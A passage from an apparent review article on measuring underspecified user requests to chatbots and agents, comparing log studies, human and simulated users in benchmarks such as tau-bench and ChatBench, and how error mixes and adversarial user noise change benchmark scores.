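|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 87% | 203 questions whose first answer disappointed | Information added by the final version | Two of the paper's authors |
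| Kirsten and colleagues | Over 75% | 500 short English questions | Too little detail for a concrete answer | GPT-4o |
| RUT-Bench | 22.6% | 1,000 English conversations | Any of six behaviours | GPT-5.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | 26% | 8,466 forum questions | A false assumption exposed by the top reply | Annotators |
| Wang, Shwartz and Gonen | 13% | 100 chatbot questions | A false assumption | The authors and lab members |
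| *Putting HUMANS first* | 13.2% | 621 cases of dissatisfaction | The user felt misunderstood | Users complained; researchers sorted the complaints |
| NoisyToolBench | 56.0% | Faulty queries by ten volunteers | A detail that the tool needs | The authors |

The two figures of about 13% aren't comparable, because the first is a share of questions, most of which were fine, and the second is a share of complaints. The first two rows also don't show that researchers leave out slightly more than other people do.

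Suppose Ana asks a chatbot "Is Bella Roma good for a group dinner?". Given Kirsten and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o would probably label this underspecified, because "good" could refer to the food, the price or the noise. Wen and colleagues would count it as an error only if Ana disliked the answer and asked again, mentioning the wheelchair. Yu and colleagues would count it if the top reply pointed out that the restaurant had closed. A study of complaints would include it only if Ana complained. The same question could therefore be faulty in all four studies or in none, even though what Ana wanted would be the same.

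These figures can't be converted into one another with a simple correction. Estimating an error rate from second attempts would require knowing how many requests succeeded, how many failed unnoticed, and how many people gave up. None of the studies recorded all of these for the same group of users.

### Whose requests are in the logs?

Three of the estimates above are based on WildChat. Its prompts come from people who got free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and agreed to have their conversations published. People who find a chatbot there probably know more about AI than most people do.

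*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, including those of about 12,000 randomly sampled users. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users in both topics and tasks. The differences between the two services were large even among their least active users.

| Subject of conversation | Least active Copilot users | Least active WildChat users |
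|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

A request like Ana's would therefore be rarer in WildChat than on a mainstream service. The effect on the error distribution is hard to predict. Heavy Copilot users wrote more complex messages and may have stated their tasks more concretely, which would make omissions rarer. But they also attempted more complex tasks, which have more details to leave out.

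Hicke and Tomlinson found many requests in WildChat with identical templates, for example for translation, which suggests that a program sent them. These requests became so common in the later part of the collection that the main analysis stops at September 2024. If a template lacks a detail, every request made from it lacks that detail too, and a researcher who samples at random would count one person's omission many times.

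Copilot is also a biased standard, since it was part of a search engine and simple factual lookups made up about half to three fifths of its conversations over the period. Every large service attracts its own mix of users and tasks, and hardly any company publishes enough to show what that mix is. The comparison is strong evidence that WildChat is unusual, but weaker evidence of what a typical log would contain.

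### How quickly do prompting habits change?

Most of the WildChat prompts in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. They may no longer represent how people write prompts if users have since learned from experience, but the evidence suggests that individuals change less than one might expect.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users over about 140,000 conversations. In each opening message, they separated the task (such as "a template email for school") from the wording around it ("I need ..."). Users kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate but soon stopped trying new wordings. By the twentieth conversation, the best-fitting curves give about 14 kinds of task but only three or four kinds of wording. Users mostly settled on their wordings in the first three to five conversations.

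People also tended to reuse wording from their early conversations. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Because some people are more polite than others, Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for stable differences between users, and early use still strongly predicted later use. They caution that chat logs cannot prove the early conversations caused the habit. Users also did not converge on a common style, as they might have if experience had taught them all the best way to ask.

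The study measured forms of expression, not completeness, so it doesn't show that people who omit details keep omitting them. If they do, errors will cluster heavily by person, and a log with many prompts from few users will be less informative than a log of the same size from many users. Zhu and colleagues point out that WildChat contains neither feedback nor a record of what users intended. Someone who stops varying their wording may have found what works, or may never have discovered that a different request would work better.

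Hicke and Tomlinson found similar persistence on Copilot. Individuals' messages became 6 to 10% more complex over time, but the change across the whole population was about three times as large. Most of the difference came from people who joined later and wrote differently from the start. The distribution of errors could shift in the same way without any individual user learning anything.

People seem to change their prompting habits when they switch to a new model. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4 when WildChat offered it. Their last prompts to GPT-3.5 were much alike, but their first prompts to GPT-4 differed from these about as much as a beginner's prompts differ from each other. These people had chosen to try a new model, so they may have been more willing to experiment than most users.

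Over a longer period, prompts have changed, but not clearly for better or worse. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change, of 14.9 percentage points, was from stating the desired action to leaving the model to infer it, for example by pasting in an error message without adding "explain this and fix it". By contrast, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that later prompts tended to be longer and more elaborate, with explicit instructions about format.

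Both trends could be real. People may now leave out details that a model can infer and specify those it would otherwise get wrong. If so, a prompt with no verb could be a reasonable shortcut rather than an error. The samples also differ, and publicly shared conversations are probably ones that somebody thought worth showing.

Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have updated their idea of what the system can infer. That is plausible, but the data come from two separate samples, so the arrival of new users could also explain the shift. An experiment can separate the two explanations. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture with one of three image models, assigned at random. The researchers then ran the same prompts on the other models to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of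 people writing differently for it. Because they knew which picture each participant was trying to reproduce, they could judge every prompt against it.

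## Do study participants and simulated users make the same errors as real users?

User logs rarely show what people wanted. Researchers can avoid that problem by assigning the goal themselves, usually by giving a task to recruited participants or to a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. They can then check each request against the known goal. But participants are pursuing somebody else's goal, and a simulator works from a written description of one, so neither will necessarily make the same errors as a person who needs the result.

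### Typing out someone else's question

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested how well people answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. The 396 multiple-choice questions, on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, came from MMLU, a widely used test of language models. The researchers gave GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B the full questions and answer options, and compared each model's accuracy with that of people who read the question and then consulted the model in their own words.

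GPT-4o labeled 34% of the conversations as having "mirrored" the benchmark, meaning that the person's first real prompt was nearly the same as the question, the model gave an answer, and the person submitted that answer. By these labels, people passed on the question more or less whole in at least 34% of conversations, because mirrored conversations exclude those in which someone typed out the full question and then overruled the model.

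Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so participants also had to retype the question. The researchers wanted to imitate a person who has a question in mind and no text to copy. This is reasonable for many requests, but it excludes real users who paste in a document or an error message, and it gives participants a reason to shorten a long problem.

Shortening the questions seems to have made GPT-4o's answers somewhat worse. The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which a participant using GPT-4o got a question wrong, even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts when given the full text. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. A major cause was that people asked a related but different question, often one that lacked information the problem required.

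It is less clear how much rewording in general contributed to the failures. In 69% of the failed GPT-4o conversations and 58% of the failed Llama ones, the first prompt was not close to the original question. But the share for all conversations could be as high as 66%, so rewording may not have been much more common in failed conversations than in successful ones.

Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer. In pilot studies, accuracy was about three percentage points higher with this bonus than without it. This small incentive therefore made little difference, though people who need the answer might still take more care than the participants did.

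Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the participant. The correlation between its results and people's accuracy on each question was 0.41 with GPT-4o as the chatbot and 0.39 with Llama, where 1 is a perfect match. Giving the chatbot the full question with no user predicted people's accuracy better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. The simulator's main fault was that it did not reproduce human mistakes, so its accuracy was too high. Training it on real conversations about 237 of the questions raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.65 on the other 159.

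### Customers from four countries

Evaluations of agents rely heavily on simulated users because the user has to respond over several turns. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to change an order or book a flight. The agent succeeds if it leaves the shop's or airline's database in exactly the right state and gives the customer the required information.

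In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria took over the customer's role in 18 of the retail tasks. The agent was always GPT-4o. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never completed in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed every time. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%, compared with 45.2% with the American participants.

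Two similar averages can hide large differences. If an agent completes every easy task and no hard ones with simulated customers, but 70% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with people, both averages are 50%. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also calculated a *calibration error*, the average gap between the two success rates across levels of difficulty:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The result would be 30 percentage points in the example if people did equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and it was 15.1 points for the American participants. The table gives the results for the five groups of participants aged 18 to 34.

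| Group, aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The difference between the two American groups was significant across all ages (50.6% against 39.4%), even after the researchers controlled for education and experience with AI. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. It is unclear how much of this comes from dialect, because the researchers kept only white participants in one group and only Black participants in the other.

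The calibration errors are probably too high. Five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty, and the same runs supplied the simulated success rates. A task that the agent completes 30% of the time has about a one in six chance (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17) of failing all five runs and being counted as a 0% task. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the "0%" tasks, and some of that gap could be luck. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. Comparisons between groups are less affected because every group is measured against the same simulated results.

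### Who caused the failures?

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible.

| Source of the failure | Human customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

They attribute the higher human figure to ambiguity, misunderstanding and people doing only part of what the task required. The samples are small, with the user causing 28 of the failures in the human conversations and 18 in the simulated ones. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 42. Real users probably do cause a larger share of failures than simulated users, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

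These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often users went wrong. If about 55% of conversations with people failed, as they did in the American sample, users caused failures in roughly 34% of all conversations. For simulated customers, the figure is 40% of the 50% that failed, or 20%.

Even the 62.2% comes from people working from scripts. They had to respond as the customer described, complete every request and invent nothing. In one task, the customer's card has $1,131 left, but the order costs more than $1,160. The customer wants to split the payment between two cards. If that is impossible, they want to know which item costs most and whether they can cancel only that one. If they can't, they want to switch everything to the cheapest version or, as a last resort, cancel the order.

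A participant who skips the third option has failed to follow the script, which may cause the task to fail, whereas a real customer who skips it may prefer to cancel. Some of the user-caused failures are therefore errors that a real customer could not make, because real customers act on their own wishes and have no script to misread. The τ-bench scripts also prevent some omissions that real customers would make, as MultiWOZ's did. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the study cannot show which is larger.

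### Simulated customers are too helpful

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench retail and airline tasks with 451 American participants and with 31 simulators. Three people attempted each task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people made it look worse, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues put down to trouble following complicated instructions. (The human success rate is not comparable with the 45.2% in *Lost in Simulation*, because the agents and tasks differ.)

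The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier to serve. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and the order number if available, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it did not remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs.

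A simulator that gives the agent more information at the start will make fewer underspecified requests. That would explain part of the agent's higher success rate, but the study did not sort requests by type of error.

The human conversations may also contain too few errors. GPT-5 checked whether each participant had played the role properly, and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. Among other things, participants had to follow the character's goals and constraints and not invent facts such as a user ID. These checks are a sensible way to catch careless work, but they could also reject a participant who forgot a constraint or gave a wrong ID. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, and one of the researchers would have kept six of those. If the filter removed mostly participants who had made errors, the agent's true success rate with people was below 63.6% and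 the gap is larger than reported.

Another problem is that participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic scoring. They judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes. So some of the "failures" in both τ-bench studies may have produced a result that a customer would accept. Participants could also have overlooked a mistake in an order they were never going to receive.

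Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, and revealed less at the start. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, up from 7%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

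### Comparing whole populations of users

A simulator can match real users on averages, such as the share of polite messages, even if it leaves out whole groups of users. For example, if half of users write long, complete requests and half write fragments, a simulator that always writes medium-length requests may have the right average length without resembling any real user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a measure that detects such omissions.

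They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, whose users are probably more technical than most. A model summarised each user's goal, and 24 simulators then pursued the same goals in new conversations. The comparison has three steps:

1. A language model describes the user's behaviour in each conversation under six headings, including how they make requests, what background they give and their style. It leaves out the topic.
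2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gets similar numbers, and an algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters.
3. The researchers compare the share of real conversations in each cluster with the share of simulated ones.

For the last step they use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) the share of simulated ones, and M(c) the average of the two. Then:

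JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) ln[P(c)/M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) ln[Q(c)/M(c)]

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, as here, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693, when no cluster contains both kinds of conversation. (The published scores all fall below this limit.)

Suppose there are only two clusters, one for users who add details bit by bit and one for users who state everything at once. If 60% of real users and 20% of simulated users are in the first cluster, M is 40% and 60%. The two sums are:

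- Real: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081
- Simulated: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.092

The divergence is half their total, about 0.086. For it to reach about 0.24, the first cluster would need to contain something like 90% of real users and 25% of simulated ones.

The table shows the scores for four of the simulators. UserLM-8b and HumanLM-opinion are small models that researchers trained to imitate users.

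| Compared with real users | Coding, overall | Writing, overall | Coding, requests only | Coding, style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 0.126 | 0.550 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 | 0.180 | 0.527 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 | 0.163 | 0.417 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 | 0.229 | 0.356 |

Chance explains most of the difference between the two sets of real users. Two random samples of 5,000 conversations from the same population, sorted into 500 clusters, would differ by roughly 499 / (4 × 5,000) = 0.025. The best simulators' coding scores are about ten times that, and all the simulators did worse on writing. UserLM-8b had the best writing score, but it was trained on WildChat data, so the test may favour it.

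Part of the gap could come from the use of different assistants. The real users had talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the replies they get. The comparison between the two sets of real users does not have this problem, because both had talked to the same kind of assistant.

Simulators matched how people make requests much better than they matched people's style, which is the most relevant result for instruction errors. The "requests" description covers how fully users specify what they want and what they leave out. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.126 for requests on coding, which is still above chance but suggests that a good simulator can approximate how real users spread their requirements over a conversation. The approximation was much worse on writing, where it scored 0.354.

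These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers told the simulators to make typing mistakes, be lazy and split information across turns. This may be why they seem to hold back more information than the simulated customers in τ-bench, and a different prompt could change that. Second, each simulator's goal came from what the original user had written. If Ana never mentioned the wheelchair, the summary of her goal would leave it out, and so would the simulator. A simulator can delay a detail that the real user eventually mentioned, but the method cannot test whether it reproduces an omission that the user never corrected.

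Better models will not necessarily close these gaps. Newer models have replaced many of those in both studies, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Mehri and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size across model families. One plausible reason is that developers train models to be helpful and clear, which many users are not. In a small test on writing, a Qwen model without that training was closer to real users than the version with it (0.557 versus 0.609, where lower is closer).

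### Is a correct ranking enough?

A developer who uses a simulator to choose the better of two agents may not care whether it behaves like a person, because it only needs to rank the agents correctly. For example, a simulated customer that raises every agent's score by ten points doesn't change the ranking.

The two τ-bench studies do not refute this defence. In each, people used only one agent, so neither study can show whether people and simulators would rank agents differently. In *ChatBench*, people used two models, and GPT-4o did better than Llama both with a user and alone. But the two models differ so much in ability that ranking them correctly is easy.

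Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the defence more directly. They replayed 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as web apps, games and design files. They scored six simulators on how well they ranked agents, how closely their overall behaviour matched real users' behaviour, and whether each replay kept the original user's goal, requirements and character.

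To rank the agents, the researchers used a language model to label each user reaction. Accepting work or ending the session counted in the agent's favour, and corrections and rejections counted against it. They compared the resulting ranking with one based on real users' reactions, using Kendall's τ. This is the number of pairs of agents in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four agents form six pairs, so if five are in the same order and one is not, τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

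No simulator led on all three scores. The one that ranked agents best came from an earlier project, SimulatorArena, while the researchers' own simulator was the most faithful to real users. This supports the defence, since the most realistic simulator was not the most useful for ranking. It also means that a good ranking is poor evidence that a simulator makes realistic errors. The ranking scores may be too high, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both the real and the simulated reactions. If it misread some kinds of reaction the same way both times, the two rankings would agree more than they should.

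Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator to see whether existing tests of simulators would detect them. For example, they removed the user's requirements, told the simulator to approve broken work, or told it to favour one agent. None of the four sets of tests from earlier studies detected more than six of the faults, and none detected the favouritism, which most directly distorts a ranking of agents. The researchers' own tests detected all ten, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they designed the tests with the gaps in earlier tests in mind and counted a fault as detected if any one score fell reliably.

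A flaw in a simulator could also raise its score on their measures. The normal simulator wrote more messages per session than real users did. When the researchers cut its sessions short, its overall behaviour moved closer to that of real users and some scores rose, even though the simulated users now left before they could check the work.

The ranking defence works best when agents differ mainly in general ability, and is weaker when they differ in how they handle faulty requests. An agent that asks good questions gains most when customers leave things out. If a simulated customer states everything in the first message, those questions only make the conversation longer, so a less careful agent may rank higher.

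A ranking also omits the size of the difference. In *ChatBench*, GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 percentage points when the models received the full questions. When people asked the questions, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried to answer on their own. A company might pay for the larger model to gain 25 points but not 5.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest that researchers compare many agents using simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and report whether the agents rank in the same order. This would cost much less than testing everything with people and would catch some wrong rankings. However, to learn which details customers leave out, researchers would need to have people bring their own requests.

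## How much does the mix of errors change a benchmark's result?

The same agent can get very different scores on two tests if one is made up mostly of underspecified requests and the other has few, because the first gives far more weight to how well the agent handles missing details.

The overall score is a weighted average. Suppose type k makes up a share wₖ of the faulty requests, and a model handles a share sₖ of that type correctly. Then:

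overall score = Σₖ wₖ sₖ

The overall score is an average of the model's scores on each type of error, weighted by each type's share of the benchmark, so it always lies between the model's best and worst scores. The mix therefore matters little if the model scores about the same on every type, and a lot if it does much worse on one of them.

### Two models that change places

NoisyToolBench, whose error shares come from ten volunteers' queries, also includes test results for each error type. One measure is how often a model asks the question the annotators expected, or tells the user when a request is beyond its tools. Wang and colleagues tested models with and without an "Ask-when-Needed" prompt, an instruction to check that a request is complete and correct before calling a tool. The table shows results for two DeepSeek models that used this prompt with step-by-step reasoning. Both models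 are old and are included only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Type | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Equal shares | Volunteers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | 0.70 | 0.80 | 25% | 56.0% |
| Multiple references | 0.70 | 0.60 | 25% | 11.3% |
| Errors | 0.40 | 0.50 | 25% | 17.3% |
| Beyond tool capabilities | 0.98 | 0.84 | 25% | 15.3% |

With equal shares, V3 leads by 0.695 to 0.685. With the volunteers' shares, R1 leads:

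- V3: 0.560 × 0.70 + 0.113 × 0.70 + 0.173 × 0.40 + 0.153 × 0.98 ≈ 0.69
- R1: 0.560 × 0.80 + 0.113 × 0.60 + 0.173 × 0.50 + 0.153 × 0.84 ≈ 0.73

R1 is better at detecting missing information, the problem in more than half of the volunteers' faulty queries, while V3 is better at rejecting requests that its tools cannot fulfil. If such requests became more common and the other three error types kept their relative sizes, V3 would overtake R1 once these requests made up about 34% of faulty queries. Their share of the volunteers' faulty queries is well below that, though it probably understates how often real users make such requests.

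Wang and colleagues do not publish an overall score. The benchmark probably has 50 test items per error type. If so, anyone who averages over all the items will get the equal-share ranking, even if they didn't intend to weight the types equally.

Neither lead is secure. With 50 items per type, a difference of 0.10 is five items, and the 95% interval for R1's lead under the volunteers' shares runs from about −0.06 to 0.14. Changing the weights can reorder models with close scores, but it leaves most of the ranking intact. Among the eight models that Wang and colleagues tested with this prompt, R1 moves from sixth place to fourth, GPT-4 ties with GPT-4o at 0.84, and the other models keep their relative order.

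The choice of measure can affect a benchmark's result more than the mix of errors does. Wang and colleagues also recorded how often the model fulfilled the user's request, for every error type except requests beyond the tools' capabilities. V3 scored higher than R1 on all three remaining types (0.36 to 0.34, 0.46 to 0.22 and 0.26 to 0.22), so no mix of them could put R1 ahead on this measure.

### Clear requests count too

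Most people who choose a model want to know how it will do on all requests, including those with nothing wrong. That depends on the error rate e and the score c on clear requests:

score on all requests = (1 − e) × c + e × Σₖ wₖ sₖ

Wang and colleagues also ran the Ask-when-Needed prompt on 200 clear requests. GPT-4o fulfilled 54% of them without the prompt and 51% with it. On the three measured types of faulty request, weighted by the volunteers' shares, the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from about 27% to 34%. The prompt therefore helps overall only if more than about 28% of requests are faulty. If the three types are weighted equally, the gain is larger and the threshold falls to about 19%.

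The volunteers' own error rate could have been 15% or 30%, so even their data do not show whether the prompt would have helped them. The loss on clear requests is only six out of 200 and may be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3 lost nothing on clear requests, and for such a model the error rate affects only how much the prompt helps.

### Noise chosen to do damage

Some researchers deliberately look for the user behaviour that a model handles worst. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, added "noise" to the messages of simulated users and to the output of tools, and measured how much worse agents did. They used five types of user noise:

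- *Ambiguous instructions* are underspecified or lack explicit constraints.
- *Inconsistent instructions* conflict with each other, possibly across several messages.
- *Redundant information* is irrelevant to the task.
- *Topic drift* moves the conversation away from the main task.
- *Boundary probing* tests the limits of what the agent knows.

They say they derived these types by manually labelling large logs of people using agents and counting how often each type occurred, and that they kept the types that were both common and harmful. They don't publish the frequencies, so nobody can use them as weights.

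To produce the noise, they had a language model G rewrite each message x according to a prompt θ. They revised the prompt repeatedly to find the version that did the most damage to a reference agent A, a strong model such as o3, without making the task impossible:

θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to the task remaining solvable

L is the loss of performance. The prompt was then kept the same for every agent, so that all of them faced the same kind of noise.

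On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, user noise lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 0.81 to 0.72. Qwen3-Max with reasoning fell from 0.87 to 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning from 0.73 to 0.65. The fall averaged about 7 percentage points across the models and ranged from 2 to 12. o3 was among the least affected, falling from 0.70 to 0.68, even though the researchers name it as an example of the agent they optimised the noise against. Faulty tool output usually did more harm than user noise, lowering GPT-5.2's success rate to 0.61. For most models, noise did the most harm in the middle of a task.

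The results for GPT-5.2 by type differ widely between the four services that the simulated users dealt with.

| Service | No noise | Ambiguous | Inconsistent | Redundant | Topic drift | Boundary probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Retail | 73.2% | 55.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| In-store | 65.0% | 47.9% | 45.0% | 53.0% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
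| Delivery | 51.0% | 53.0% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% |

Wang, Chen and colleagues' detailed results don't support their conclusion that contradictions do the most harm and ambiguity only a little. In retail, ambiguity was the most damaging type for every model listed, and it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 18 or 19 points in two of the services. In delivery, most kinds of noise left GPT-5.2's score unchanged or raised it slightly.

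The airline figures need particular caution. They are consistent with 12 tasks run four times each, so a single task would be able to move a score by 8 points. The boundary probing score is also identical to the noise-free score for all 16 models listed, which would be a strange coincidence unless the probing had no effect or the table contains an error.

The published examples are also milder than the names of the types suggest. The original user wants to know how many suitcases they can bring "with my reservation", and the ambiguous version only drops those three words. In the inconsistent version, the user is uncertain but doesn't contradict themselves: they think the limit is one or three, depending on the ticket, and ask for the correct number.

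Even with perfect labels, such a test would measure robustness, or how well an agent copes with difficult input, rather than everyday performance. The researchers chose the types partly for the trouble they cause, then searched for wording that causes more. They also required every task to stay solvable, which excludes some faults that real users produce, such as asking for something no tool can do. If a fifth of conversations contained this noise, GPT-5.2's success rate on τ²-bench would be 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.72 ≈ 0.79. That is a fall of 2 points, compared with 9 if every conversation contained it, but ordinary faults could do more or less harm than this noise.

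In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched separately for the simulated user most damaging to each agent. Their method runs conversations, identifies where the agent failed, and rewrites the simulated user's personality to make such failures more likely. It rejects personalities with which the agent too often fails because the simulated user got the task wrong. On τ³-bench's telecom tasks, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 81.5% with the standard simulated user to 56.2% with the one the search selected.

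Difficult behaviour that the researchers had not selected for its effect lowered scores much less and sometimes raised them. A simulated user who went off on tangents lowered GPT-5.4's telecom score by 14.2 points but raised its retail score by 6.2. The effect also depended on which model played the user. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 played the same personality, the 25-point loss in telecom shrank to 4 or 5 points.

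These searches have some value as a guide to real use, because standard simulated users are too cooperative and the selected personalities behaved more like real customers on a combined index for airline and retail tasks. But Xie and colleagues chose each personality because the agent did badly with it, so the resulting scores are weak evidence of how the agent would do with the average customer.

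Basing tests on real users' behaviour does not ensure a realistic mix of errors either. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used patterns such as intentions spread over several messages and switches between tasks and casual chat. None of 57 models scored above 15%. These behaviours are evidently hard for models, but how often a real user's request would fail depends on how common they are.

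### Details that arrive late

A user who leaves something out may mention it later, and whether the model then recovers matters more than the omission itself. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces. A simulated user gave a model at most one piece per message.

In one example, Jay wants 60 snowballs, makes 20 an hour, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. The melting rate comes last, so a model that answers before receiving it will calculate three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

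The 15 models did 39% worse on average when they got the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they got it all at once. They kept 95% of their original performance in a control condition that put all the pieces into one message as bullet points, so the loss came mostly from the timing, not the rewording. The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on it after new information had arrived.

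Much of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores near the top of the range (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

Laban and colleagues say that their simulated conversations do not represent real ones and that they are studying models, not users. They also think the real losses are probably larger, because their simulated user never strays from the task and always supplies enough information by the end. This second claim is less certain, because they split the instructions as finely as possible, which they admit can seem adversarial, and because a real user can object to a wrong answer or start again.

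The share of conversations that are underspecified matters at least as much. Suppose a model performs 39% worse in those conversations and no worse in others. If 22.6% of conversations are underspecified, the share that the RUT-Bench study found faulty in WildChat, overall performance falls by about 9%. If 75% are, roughly the share Kirsten and colleagues found for short WildChat questions, it falls by about 29%. Neither study measured exactly the share needed here, but the uncertainty about users is large enough to triple the estimated loss.

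The models in that study are old, and training can remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for the final message and then answer as they would a complete request. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The intervals are about 6 points either side because the tests contain only about 100 instructions per task. *MAIGO* (2026) uses larger sets, including 1,319 maths problems, which would narrow the interval to about 2.5 points either side.

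Waiting works well in these tests because more details always come. It would only cause delay with users who have already said everything. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) provides all the details early in 21% of its conversations, so that a model can't succeed just by counting messages.

Xie and colleagues tested newer models on three of Laban and colleagues' tasks. With a standard simulated user, GPT-5.4 scored 89.9% in maths, 65.2% in database queries and 52.6% in calling tools. In the original study, GPT-4.1 scored 70.7%, 46.0% and 62.9% on the same tasks. The simulated users differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests progress on the first two tasks and none on the third. When the simulated user had the personality most damaging to GPT-5.4, the model's maths score fell to 56.2%. GLM-5.2 lost less than a point with the personality selected for it.

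### Vague software issues

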